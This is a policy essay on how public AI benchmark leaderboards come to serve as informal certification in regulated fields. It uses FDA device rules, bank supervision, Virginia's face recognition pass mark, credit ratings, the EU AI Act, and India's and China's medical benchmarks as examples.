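# When public leaderboards become quasi-certification for deploying AI in regulated industries

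## What a leaderboard measures and what a licence permits

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two AI tools that answer doctors' clinical questions in plain language. They cost about the same and both vendors say their product is safe, but one tool runs on the model ranked first on a public leaderboard, a table that orders AI systems by their test scores. The purchasing committee has a few weeks to decide and no laboratory of its own, and the ranking is the only information it has that resembles an outside opinion.

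Leaderboards of this kind exist for AI in medicine, finance and law, and governments run, host or cite some of them. The law in all three fields restricts who may sell a product, run a bank or give advice, and a leaderboard's publisher cannot lift those restrictions. Buyers and officials can still come to treat a high rank as permission to deploy a system that no regulator has examined. Quasi-certification means treating a score or rank as a certificate, though its publisher has none of a certifier's duties and the score has no legal effect. Whether the hospital is about to do this depends on what the test measured and what real permission would have involved.

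### Scores, certificates and licences

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. In medicine the tasks are often exam questions, and the score is the share that the system answers correctly. A rank shows only how a system's score compares with the others, so a system that answers 60% correctly comes first if the rest manage 55%. The committee learns which system did best on those tasks on the day of the test, but not how often the tool will be wrong about the hospital's own patients or what a tired doctor will do with a wrong answer. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, likewise says that non-clinical benchmarking in general measures performance at one moment and can miss problems that come from users, workflow or the patient population.

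*Artificial Intelligence Certification* (Hadfield, Arai and colleagues, 2024) defines certification as a process in which an independent body attests that an organisation, its staff, its systems or its products meet specified objective standards. The certifying body typically needs accreditation from another body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, and most such schemes rest on some government oversight. A leaderboard's publisher does not need anyone's approval, whether it is a careful university group or a company with its own product in the table.

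A licence is legal permission to sell, use or practise, which an authority grants and can withdraw. A product without a certificate may be hard to sell, but selling without a licence is an offence where the law requires one.

A high score looks most like a licence when the questions come from exams written for people. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) cites researchers at the University of California and the University of Virginia who found that developers had built medical benchmarks, somewhat arbitrarily, from medical licensing questions. It is then natural to announce that a model has passed the exam doctors must pass, but the model has only been tested on exam questions. A doctor must also complete supervised practice, and a medical board can later discipline the doctor or take the licence away.

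### What a clearance adds to a score

In September 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared Chest XRay, a product derived from a foundation model, which is a large general model that can serve as the base for many products. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route, which requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. The clearance covers software that helps detect and locate lung nodules, collapsed lungs and other chest abnormalities. It does not permit the use of the same foundation model to advise patients about chest pain.

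| | Leaderboard rank | Licence (here, a US device clearance) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Often a general model, not the product on sale | A named product, in the version its maker submitted |
| Use | The tasks in the benchmark | An intended use that the maker must state |
| Issuer | Whoever publishes the table, usually with no legal duty to buyers | A public authority acting under statute |
| After sale | A new score, if somebody reruns the test | A duty on the maker to report serious harm |
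| Withdrawal | The system drops down the table and sales continue | The authority can take the product off the market |

The version matters more for language models than for older software, because the model underneath a product can change without its maker doing anything. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists three sources of change that concern the agency: the maker's own updates, the continuing evolution of the model, and updates by an outside developer of the foundation model. One existing tool for handling such changes is a predetermined change control plan, which lets the maker carry out certain changes described in advance without a new application. Leaderboards have no equivalent, so if a vendor earns first place in March and swaps the model in June under the same brand name, the March score is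 for a system that a hospital can no longer buy.

FDA clearance does not prove that a device is safe. Tobey and colleagues quote a 2025 summit report in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which warned that clearance "does not necessarily require demonstration of improved clinical outcomes." They also describe a study in which researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale examined roughly 1,000 FDA-cleared AI devices. Most of the recalled devices from public companies had never been clinically tested, and many of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Some licences arguably rest on thinner evidence than a good benchmark provides. However, the researchers could count these failures because the products had makers who could recall them and a regulator that kept a record of what it had cleared, and no comparable record exists for systems that hospitals adopted because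 of their leaderboard rank.

### Products, institutions and people

Formal permission takes a different form in each of the three sectors. The United States serves as the example here.

In medicine, the FDA regulates products according to their intended use. It has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but few if any are generative, meaning that they produce open-ended text or images. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that none were. However, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, reports that the FDA cleared a narrow language-model function from the company UpDoc in December 2025. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, so the disagreement may be about what counts as generative.

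A great deal of medical software needs no clearance at all. Congress took some clinical decision support, software that helps health professionals decide on care, out of the definition of a device. In guidance of January 2026 the FDA explained the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or published clinical guidelines.
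- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that nobody has to rely primarily on the software.

Small differences in what a tool does can determine whether the FDA applies its device rules. The agency does not intend to enforce them against otherwise qualifying software that suggests a particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions. If the same software also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the agency treats it as a device. A tool that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can go without review, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours cannot. Software that makes recommendations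 to patients or their carers rather than professionals remains a device.

The hospital's two tools answer doctors' questions in text, so both may well fall under the exclusion. It is unclear whether they meet the condition on independent review, because the reasons a language model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. Conversation also complicates the question because, as Arnold & Porter note, a tool might begin with general information and become more directive as the exchange goes on. If the vendors have judged the matter correctly, neither tool has or needs a clearance. The committee's file contains no licence to compare with first place on the leaderboard.

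A bank holds a charter, and supervisors examine how it manages its risks, including the risks of the models it uses, but they do not license the models. The federal banking agencies revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026 and left out generative AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell read the guidance as leaving generative AI tools subject to the risk-management expectations that apply to banks in general.

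Supervisors have since added detail. The OCC (2026) has written a framework for examiners who evaluate banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence" in work such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. Its headings include permitted use, vendor risk, testing and performance monitoring. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, also have new questions and risk tiers for inspecting AI. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people familiar with the matter who said banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks. All of this scrutiny falls on the bank, so a bank that picked its model from a leaderboard would have to defend that choice itself.

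In law, the licence belongs to a person. A state's highest court typically admits lawyers to practise after a bar exam and a character review, and it can later suspend or disbar them. The research software a lawyer uses usually needs no licence. If it invents a case and the lawyer cites it, the lawyer answers to the judge. Rules against the unauthorised practice of law may apply to a company that sells legal advice directly to the public, although the boundary between software and advice is unsettled. Medicine has a similar arrangement alongside its device rules. Tobey and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the corporate practice of medicine doctrine, which reserves medical decisions for licensed physicians, to require closer human oversight of AI tools.

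### The gap that a rank can fill

Many of the best-known leaderboards rank general-purpose language models, which none of these regimes licenses. Innolitics quotes the FDA as saying that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices." Similarly, bank supervisors assess the bank that uses a model, and courts assess the lawyer who uses one.

Some of these models reach the public without a licensed professional in between. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots do not currently fall within the FDA's remit, even though nearly a quarter of language-model users in one study said they had used a model for their mental health. The rule that advice software for patients is a device applies only to products whose makers intend them for a medical purpose, and the maker of a general chatbot can say it has no such intention. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman,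 told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space," for example by sticking to administrative work. European lawmakers faced a similar problem. Tobey and colleagues recall that the EU's AI Act treated general chatbots as a standard example of limited risk, and that people then turned out to be using them as therapists.

The FDA may narrow the gap. In August 2026 it announced a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices that considers making benchmarks part of the agency's own review (FDA, 2026). The idea borrows from how medicine trains and licenses doctors. A device would first go through benchmarking and then through what the agency calls clinical confirmation, which could mean testing the device on past patients' data, running it silently alongside real care, or conducting a full prospective study. Test scores would then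 have an official role, but a much smaller one than leaderboards encourage people to give them. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the maker would have to evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model. Foundation-model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models with the agency, but Innolitics notes that such a filing would not authorise the model for any use.

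None of this is policy yet. On the web page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in how it regulates. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, counted hundreds of public comments by early November. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. It notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that key guidance came years after the plan. *Considerations* also leaves open which generative tools count as devices, which is what the hospital would most like to know.

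Private certification could have given buyers something more reliable than a leaderboard rank in the meantime. Hadfield and colleagues judged in 2024 that the necessary system was "almost ready but not running yet." Demand was weak, standards were uncertain, and certifiers had little reason to invest until buyers asked for certificates. Buyers can already consult a leaderboard for free.

### Three tests for quasi-certification

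Reading a leaderboard is not in itself a mistake, and a vendor that boasts about its rank has not thereby certified anything. A rank has become a quasi-certificate when three things are true together:

1. **Buyers or officials act on the score.** A hospital signs a contract because of it, or an agency puts a system on an approved list.
2. **The score replaces checks that they would otherwise make.** The most important of these is local validation, in which the deployer (the hospital, bank, law firm or agency that puts the system to use) tests it on its own cases, with its own users and in its own workflow.
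3. **Nobody answers for the score's being wrong.** The publisher owes the buyer nothing, the vendor has promised nothing about the score, and no authority has taken on the job of checking it.

If the hospital uses the leaderboard to cut twelve products down to two and then tries both on its own records for a month, the score has replaced very little of its own testing. If it skips the trial because one product ranked first, it is treating the score as a certificate. When a vendor guarantees a level of accuracy in the contract, at least one party is accountable for the score, whatever a court would later decide about liability for an injured patient. Official backing does not show whether anyone is accountable, because an agency can cite a benchmark in its guidance without accepting any duty to verify the scores.

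Replacement is the hardest of the three to prove because it requires knowing what the buyer would have done without the leaderboard, and purchasing files seldom record the tests a committee decided not to run. Press releases about first-place rankings are easy to find, but they show what vendors hope buyers will do, not whether a hospital, bank or law firm dropped a check because of a ranking.

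## How a test score becomes permission to use a system

The clearest documented case of a benchmark score becoming permission to use a system comes from a Virginia law, partly because lawmakers document their decisions better than purchasing committees do. In 2022 the state's legislature wrote a minimum test score for face recognition algorithms, which compare photographs of faces, into a statute. A state purchasing office later published a list of products that had reached that score. The law concerned policing rather than medicine, finance or legal services.

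The full process has five steps:

1. A public body tests systems from many vendors.
2. It publishes the scores.
3. A different body adopts one score as the pass mark.
4. Purchasers copy the list of systems that passed, instead of evaluating the systems themselves.
5. Vendors without a score can no longer sell to those purchasers.

Testers report a measurement, rule-makers choose a number, and purchasers look for a name on a list, so nobody in this chain has to decide that a system is safe. In Virginia, the first three steps plainly happened and the statute imposed the fifth, but there is very little sign of the fourth.

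### What NIST tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory in the US Department of Commerce, has tested face recognition for more than twenty years. NIST ran its 2002 round to help government and law enforcement agencies determine "where and how facial recognition technology can best be deployed." A legislature that consults the scores is therefore using them roughly as NIST intended.

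NIST does not offer the scores as approvals, though. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) states that naming a product implies no recommendation or endorsement, and does not mean that the product is the best available for the purpose. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, concedes in its favourable account of the law, *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022), that NIST's programme was "not currently configured to establish or certify an accuracy standard." It defends the choice of test on the grounds that NIST compares all vendors on the same images and that the federal government already relies on the results for security work.

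Vendors submit their algorithms voluntarily, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, and NIST runs them on its own collections of images. The two main tasks are verification and identification. In verification, the algorithm compares two images to decide whether they show the same person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. In identification, it compares one image with a database to find out who the person is. The Policing Project's *Why Testing Face Recognition Technology Is Critical*, a brief for legislators, says police mostly use the technology for identification. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, the software returns possible matches from mugshots or driving licence photographs, and somebody reviews them.

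### Virginia's pass mark

From July 2021, Virginia barred local police from using face recognition unless the legislature explicitly authorised it. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that lawmakers voted to lift the ban eight months after it took effect. The Security Industry Association attributes the reversal partly to several murders in northern Virginia that supporters of the bill thought the technology could have helped investigate. The association also says Virginia became the first state to require a NIST evaluation for police face recognition systems.

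The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* set the new rule for the State Police, and matching sections covered local and campus police. The state's purchasing division could approve only systems that NIST had evaluated. The algorithm also needed a true positive rate of at least 98% on one or more NIST datasets "relevant to the application," with "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. Approved vendors had to supply NIST results every year to show that they still complied.

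The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) lists approved algorithms by developer and version, and sets out how the division applied the rule. Every algorithm on the list had reached 98% on at least five of NIST's verification datasets or on three of its identification datasets. This was stricter in one respect than the statute, which required only one dataset. But the statute also required that dataset to be relevant to the use, and the directive repeats this condition without explaining how the division judged relevance. An algorithm could meet the numerical threshold through verification, which is not what police usually need. NIST (2019) required developers to show high accuracy at verification before they could even take part in the identification test.

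The list looks much like a register of certified products. It names particular versions, an identifiable office issued it, and the standard is public. Yet the division states that inclusion "does not constitute an endorsement" of any product or vendor. Government offices routinely use such language, probably more to avoid appearing to advertise than because they doubt the algorithms. Even so, a police chief who relied on the list had no recommendation from the agency that tested the algorithms and no endorsement from the office that approved them. The score had gained legal effect, although no one had taken on a certifier's duties.

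The division told police to confirm with their vendor that the algorithm they were using was the one that had met the threshold. The State Police's own system shows why this was sensible. The force had bought the system from DataWorks Plus, but the algorithm came from Rank One Computing. A state review found that the algorithms updated automatically during routine maintenance, and the force's annual reports listed RankOne-014 for 2022 and RankOne-015 for 2024. A force with such a system could move from a tested version to an untested one without buying anything.

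The directive also warns that fair outcomes depend on trained examiners, adherence to policy and sound investigative practice. The legislature had partly provided for this by requiring State Police policy to include training and confirmation of initial findings by a second examiner. It also barred police from using a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause for a warrant, and from tracking people through public spaces in real time. It would therefore be unfair to say the law treats a 98% score as sufficient grounds for an arrest.

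### What 98 percent leaves out

A true positive rate is how often the system finds the right person when there is one to find. For identification, the heading of Virginia's list refers to results with R = 1 and T = 0. R is the number of candidates examined, so at R = 1 only the system's first choice counts. T is the minimum similarity score, and at zero the system offers a first choice however weak the resemblance.

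Suppose police run 1,000 searches, and the person they want is in the database in 600 of them. A system that scores exactly 98% puts the right person first 588 times. In the other 412 searches it puts a stranger first, and its score is still 98%. Examiners would have to reject all 412. Police could suppress many of these false candidates by setting a higher threshold, but neither the statute nor the directive sets a limit on false positives in identification. This is a serious omission, because a wrongful arrest based on face recognition starts with a false positive. (Verification scores are less exposed to the problem, since NIST measures misses there while holding the rate of false matches fixed.)

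The phrase "minimal performance variations" is another problem, because neither the statute nor the directive defines it. An algorithm that found 99.8% of white men and 98% of black women would have a gap of 1.8 percentage points, which sounds minimal, but it would miss black women ten times as often, at 2% against 0.2%. An official could approve or reject the algorithm depending on which comparison she chose. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a training document for prosecutors and police, summarises the bill as requiring 98% true positives "across all demographic groups." That would have been a clearer test, but the legislature did not enact that wording, and the algorithm in this example would pass it anyway.

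How much this matters depends on which algorithms a state admits. In December 2019 NIST published a study of demographic differences in nearly 200 algorithms. One of its researchers told Scientific American that most showed some difference between groups, that the differences were generally larger for false positives, and that the worst algorithms made up to 100 times more errors for some groups than for others. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, replied that the most accurate algorithms had "vanishingly small" differences and that the results were poor for some algorithms because anyone could enter the test. If that is right, a pass mark would help by keeping out the worst algorithms. But Virginia's only numerical threshold applied to true positives, while the differences were generally larger for false positives.

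### Whether the police used the list

Virginia's legislature asked for a review, due by November 2025, of how police use facial recognition. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no department had reported using the technology in 2023 or 2024. The State Police had a system throughout 2022 and 2023 but reported no use of it, and gave it up in March 2024.

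The department then surveyed 199 local and campus forces to find out why, and received 154 usable replies. Three forces said they had used face recognition. Two of them had withheld their data because of ongoing investigations, which the law allowed, and the third had not known about the reporting requirement. The other 151 said they had not used it. Of these, 132 had never considered it, most often because they lacked money or the idea had not come up, and 106 of the 132 did not expect to consider it in the next two years.

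The survey offers no evidence that the approved list led any force to buy a system or skip a check. The law excluded vendors without a NIST score, but they may have lost very few sales because the market had almost no buyers. A force could ask the division to review an unlisted algorithm, but the algorithm would still need NIST results. Some vendors have complained about the test itself. Biometric Update's *Face biometrics vendors Oosto and FaceTec identify limitations to NIST FRVTs* reports Oosto's argument that the benchmark suits video surveillance poorly. Oosto has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but a single compulsory test does favour companies whose products resemble what it tests.

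One line in the review comes closer to showing a score replacing local validation. It states that NIST periodically conducted the State Police's "quality assurance testing" between 2022 and 2024. NIST tests algorithms that developers submit, using its own images, and does not test a police force's installed system, photographs or examiners. The line may be loosely worded, and it does not show that the force cancelled a test it would otherwise have run. But someone evidently thought that NIST's work could count as the force's quality assurance testing.

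### NIST scores and errors in police work

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) cautions that its low error rates come mostly from excellent mugshots, taken of cooperative people with an attendant present. NIST's 2019 report notes that in at least 5% of images, the algorithm often finds the right person but with a similarity score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones, so a human has to decide.

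Police often have to work with poor pictures. The Policing Project calculates from NIST's results that the best algorithm makes seven times more errors on webcam-quality images than on high-quality ones. The higher error rate can still be small, so the increase alone does not show that the algorithm is unfit for police work, but many street cameras take worse pictures than a webcam at a service desk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the arrest of Christopher Gatlin after software identified him from a grainy photograph of a hooded, partly hidden face. Police had no corroborating evidence. A better algorithm might not have helped him, because the photograph could not support a reliable identification.

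*Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025) compares laboratory accuracy of up to 99.95% with live trials by London's Metropolitan Police, where an independent review could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. This is not a controlled comparison, because the London cameras were scanning passers-by and the 99.95% belongs to the best recent models, not to the system in those trials. By contrast, a retired police major told Virginia lawmakers that analysts had used face recognition in thousands of cases with no misidentifications. Nobody appears to have audited that claim, and a police unit may never learn about some of its mistakes.

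No study has taken several algorithms with known NIST scores, followed them through real investigations and counted the errors. Canmetin and colleagues say that independent research on real-world impact is lacking because it is so hard for outsiders to do. Virginia's reporting rules would not have filled the gap even if police had used the technology heavily, because they required counts of searches, candidate lists, investigative leads and closed cases, but not of leads that pointed to the wrong person.

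The Policing Project would keep NIST scores as a minimum and add two further stages. The first would test the whole system, including the human reviewer, under simulated conditions, and the second would be operational testing on the images and databases that a police force uses. The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, is warier and argues that relying solely on test scores can hide deeper problems. Both groups reject the score as a sufficient test, but they differ over whether making it mandatory makes the later stages more likely or gives legislators an excuse not to require them. For accuracy, Virginia's legislature required only a score, with no operational test.

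The act expired on July 1, 2026. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* now forbids campus police to buy or deploy face recognition unless a statute expressly authorises it. An algorithm that a campus force could lawfully have used on June 30 needed new legislation on July 1, even though its NIST scores had not changed, because the permission had come from the legislature.

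### Credit ratings as regulatory licences

Financial regulators have been giving private judgements legal force for much longer. A credit rating is an opinion, expressed as a letter grade, on how likely a borrower is to repay. John Moody began publishing ratings of railway bonds in 1909 and sold them to investors. In 1931 the US Comptroller of the Currency let national banks keep higher-rated bonds on their books at cost but made them write down lower-rated ones. Five years later the Comptroller barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds if the ratings came from firms it recognised, and other regulators then used its list of firms.

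The law professor Frank Partnoy argued in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999) that such rules changed what the rating agencies were selling. Investors had paid for information, so an agency that was often wrong would lose its reputation and then its customers. Once regulated buyers received better treatment for holding highly rated bonds, issuers needed ratings to reach those buyers, even if investors learned nothing from them. Partnoy called this product a "regulatory license." Because a bond with an inaccurate high rating still received the favourable treatment, an agency could prosper even if its ratings were unreliable. He proposed that regulators instead use credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand from riskier borrowers.

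One objection is that investors were buying ratings for two decades before any federal rule required them. More direct evidence that ratings carry information comes from *The Information Value of Bond Ratings* (Doron Kliger and Oded Sarig, 2000), which studied Moody's 1982 split of its broad grades into finer ones. The issuers' finances had not changed, and rules that depended on the broad grades treated the bonds as before. Bond prices still rose where the finer grade was better than investors had expected and fell where it was worse.

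Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan found evidence for Partnoy's view in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (2010). In 2003 the SEC recognised a Canadian agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service, which had been rating companies for years. Bond yields then moved in the direction Dominion's ratings implied. A rating one notch better was associated with borrowing costs about 0.39 percentage points lower, and the effect was larger around the cutoff between investment-grade and speculative bonds, where many rules applied. Recognition might have raised investors' opinion of Dominion, but that would not easily explain why the effect was larger around the cutoff. Together, the two studies suggest that ratings had some value as information and additional value because of the rules. They support Partnoy's claim that rules create their own demand for ratings better than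 they support the stronger claim that accuracy hardly mattered.

After large numbers of top-rated mortgage securities failed in the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told federal agencies to replace their reliance on credit ratings with other standards of creditworthiness, in Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency required banks to determine for themselves whether an issuer could meet its commitments. Banks could still consult ratings, but a rating alone no longer satisfied the rule. Progress elsewhere was slow, and the SEC was still deleting references to ratings in 2023. In *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (2017), Partnoy concluded that the reforms had done little to reduce dependence on the rating agencies. Defenders of the agencies can argue that this continued dependence shows ratings are useful. The reform can't settle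 which view is right, because private contracts and investment mandates also continued to refer to ratings.

### How far the comparison goes

Virginia's law fits Partnoy's account well. Before 2022, police could use a NIST score to learn about an algorithm. Afterwards, a vendor also needed a score to sell to them. As with investment grade, the legal benefit came from reaching a cutoff, in this case 98%. An algorithm at 97.9% did not qualify, and a vendor that improved from 98% to 99.9% gained nothing further under the rule.

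Rating agencies and NIST have different incentives. The agencies are private companies that earn most of their fees from the issuers they rate, and for decades they defended themselves in court by calling their ratings opinions. NIST is a public laboratory with no comparable reason to be generous to a vendor. On incentives, the comparison with rating agencies fits better when a leaderboard's publisher depends on the companies it ranks, or is one of them.

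Credit ratings are also easier to check than benchmark scores, because researchers can compare a century of grades with whether borrowers repaid or defaulted. If a doctor follows a wrong answer from a language model, the error may never appear in any record, so a regulator that adopted a poor benchmark might take much longer to discover the problem.

The most important difference is that a leaderboard that no rule relies on cannot confer a regulatory licence. Its rank matters only as much as buyers trust it. Partnoy's argument applies once official backing changes what a deployer may lawfully do, and a mention in guidance usually doesn't do that. The FDA's idea of using benchmarks in its reviews of generative AI devices would come closer. But the agency is considering them alongside clinical confirmation of the finished device, and Virginia's statute had no equivalent of that second stage.

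## Which medical, financial and legal benchmarks have official backing

A statute made Virginia's 98% threshold a condition of sale, which was about the strongest official backing a benchmark can get. No medical, financial or legal benchmark for AI appears to have that much backing. Official backing here means any public role in a benchmark. Governments run some tests, host or help build others, and mention a few in guidance. Most of this activity is in medicine. Financial supervisors have mainly left banks to test their own systems, and legal regulators have done almost nothing with benchmarks.

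### Benchmarks in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the existing law most easily mistaken for a pass mark in all three sectors. Its "high-risk" category includes credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, tools that help judges research and apply the law, and many medical devices that contain AI. Branford and Kraft (2026) write in *The Benchmark Trap* that the Act requires the benchmarking of "accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" in high-risk systems, and that this determines whether a model can go on the market. If they are right, the Act would work like Virginia's law but apply across the EU.

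The text of the Act is much looser. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires the European Commission to "encourage" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but doesn't name a benchmark or set a score. The provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 9 also requires the provider to define metrics and thresholds that suit the system's intended purpose before testing the system against them. A company selling credit-scoring software might declare 91% accuracy on a test it chose itself. An authority could then ask whether 91% is appropriate for deciding who gets a loan, and the software's position on a leaderboard would not answer that question.

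The legal benefit comes from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Branford and Kraft could still be partly right, because a harmonised standard might one day specify a benchmark and a minimum score. Even then, the standards are voluntary, so a provider could prove compliance in some other way, which Virginia's vendors could not do.

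A high benchmark score can bring a developer extra duties under the EU AI Act. Article 51 lets the Commission use benchmarks to help decide whether a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities." A model that has them is classed as posing systemic risk, and its developer must, among other things, assess and reduce those risks.

The Act takes effect in stages, which matters to anyone who treats it as a working system of approval. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. The original text applied the high-risk rules to uses such as credit scoring from August 2026, and to products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, largely because the harmonised standards were not ready.

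Researchers have tried to supply the missing measurements. In 2024, a team from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI, which translates the EU AI Act's broad requirements into technical ones and matches them with existing benchmarks. The team scored 12 well-known language models and published the results on a public leaderboard. A European Commission spokesperson welcomed the work as a first step. A good COMPL-AI score creates no presumption of conformity with the Act, though a buyer could easily mistake it for a compliance check because of the name.

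### India's BODH

India has gone further than the EU in building a test of its own. In February 2026 the health ministry launched BODH, the Benchmarking Open Data Platform for Health AI. The Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, a public university, built it with the National Health Authority, which runs the country's public health insurance scheme and its digital records network. The two had agreed to work together in late 2024, when they promised "publicly verifiable performance benchmarks" for models that diagnose disease, according to Ang's *India to harness ABDM data to develop public AI*.

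There is a good case for an Indian test. In Rediff's *How India Is Leading The Way In Health AI Benchmarking* (2026), the authority's chief executive, Sunil Kumar Barnwal, warns that systems trained on foreign data may work poorly in India because diseases, populations and medical practice differ. BODH uses a federated design, in which patient records stay with the hospital or laboratory that created them and the model is sent there. The Tribune reports that the platform is meant to assess performance, robustness, bias and how well a model generalises. The test sets are private and held centrally, according to Millennium Post's *Health Minister JP Nadda launches BODH AI at India AI Impact Summit*, so developers should not be able to study the questions beforehand.

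Official descriptions of BODH's purpose differ. In March 2026, *Trust, Diversity and Inclusion* (2026), from the government's Press Information Bureau, presented the platform as a way to test health AI before deployment at scale, and said it would play a critical role in ensuring that doctors' tools are safe and reliable. Four months later, the bureau's *Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission* (2026) described it as a place where developers can train models without seeing raw patient data, and did not mention testing. A platform can do both if it keeps training records strictly separate from test records. Rediff reports that officials also hope the platform will strengthen the use of AI in handling claims under the public insurance scheme, which processes nearly 40,000 a day.

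Nisheeth Srivastava, who led the work at IIT Kanpur, expects BODH to replace randomised controlled trials as the default third-party audit of health AI in India and worldwide, Millennium Post reports. This is hard to accept, because a trial can show whether a tool improved patients' health by comparing patients whose doctors used it with similar patients whose doctors did not. BODH can establish how well a model reads existing records. That is cheaper and faster, and may well catch models that fail on Indian patients, but it cannot show what doctors do with the output.

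BODH does not seem to have published any results, so there is no leaderboard yet for hospitals to misread. Neither of the press office's accounts gives a score or names a tested product, and in May, three months after the launch, Rediff still described the platform as under development. *SAHI and BODH*, a July 2026 article from the Indian think tank IMPRI, also found no data on how many tools BODH had validated.

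Passing BODH is not compulsory either. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare launched it alongside its *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India (SAHI)* (2026), whose preface says it is "not conceived as a rigid or prescriptive document." The strategy recommends evaluating systems in proportion to their risk and testing the riskier ones prospectively, on new cases as they arise. It also asks public purchasers to give weight to outcomes and safety, and to try products in real health services before expanding their use. None of these recommendations makes a BODH score a condition of purchase. ICTworks, a site on technology in international development, points out that procurement reform would require changes to treasury rules, and that the strategy does not explain how to make them. The drug regulator decides whether a diagnostic product can be sold. According to IMPRI,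 it published draft guidance in October 2025 that sorts medical software into four risk classes.

Indian public healthcare already uses AI widely. The ministry says that more than 282 million consultations on eSanjeevani, the national telemedicine service, have used AI-generated suggestions of possible diagnoses since April 2023. IMPRI gives 282 million as the total for all consultations and puts the number assisted by AI at around 12 million. The service had been using AI for almost three years before the official benchmark, BODH, launched.

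### Beijing's evaluation centre and Shanghai's MedBench

Beijing has a testing service already open to applicants. It belongs to a national base for piloting medical AI, which the city began developing in 2025, according to the Beijing Municipal Health Commission's *From Laying a Solid Foundation to Empowerment and Efficiency Enhancement* (2026). In its introduction to its medical AI evaluation system, the commission says that applicants provide access to a model, and the platform selects suitable tasks, runs them and produces a report. Experts review the results. The full design has more than 70 tasks in six areas, ranging from medical ethics to specialist treatment decisions.

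Only the thoracic surgery service was ready when the commission wrote its description. It covers more than ten diseases of the lungs, thymus and oesophagus, with over 20 tasks such as diagnosis and reasoning from scans. The centre calls itself an impartial third party. The commission mentions no pass mark or public ranking. A report on one model in one specialty is less likely than a league table to mislead buyers, because it prompts them to ask what the model got wrong. But if hospitals began asking vendors for the Beijing report without reading it, it could become a quasi-certificate too.

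MedBench, run by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, ranks medical AI models. *MedBench v4* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 700,000 tasks across 24 main specialties, which clinicians from over 500 institutions helped review. The tasks cover text, medical images and agents, which are systems that plan several steps and use other software. A national pilot base for healthcare AI hosts the platform, and the laboratory matches the tasks to uses of AI set out by China's National Health Commission. In early 2025 the laboratory also opened a testing centre for medical large models, with 12 healthcare institutions as its initial validation sites. Xinhua's *China sets up first medical large model application testing center in Shanghai* (2025) called it the country's first centre of its kind.

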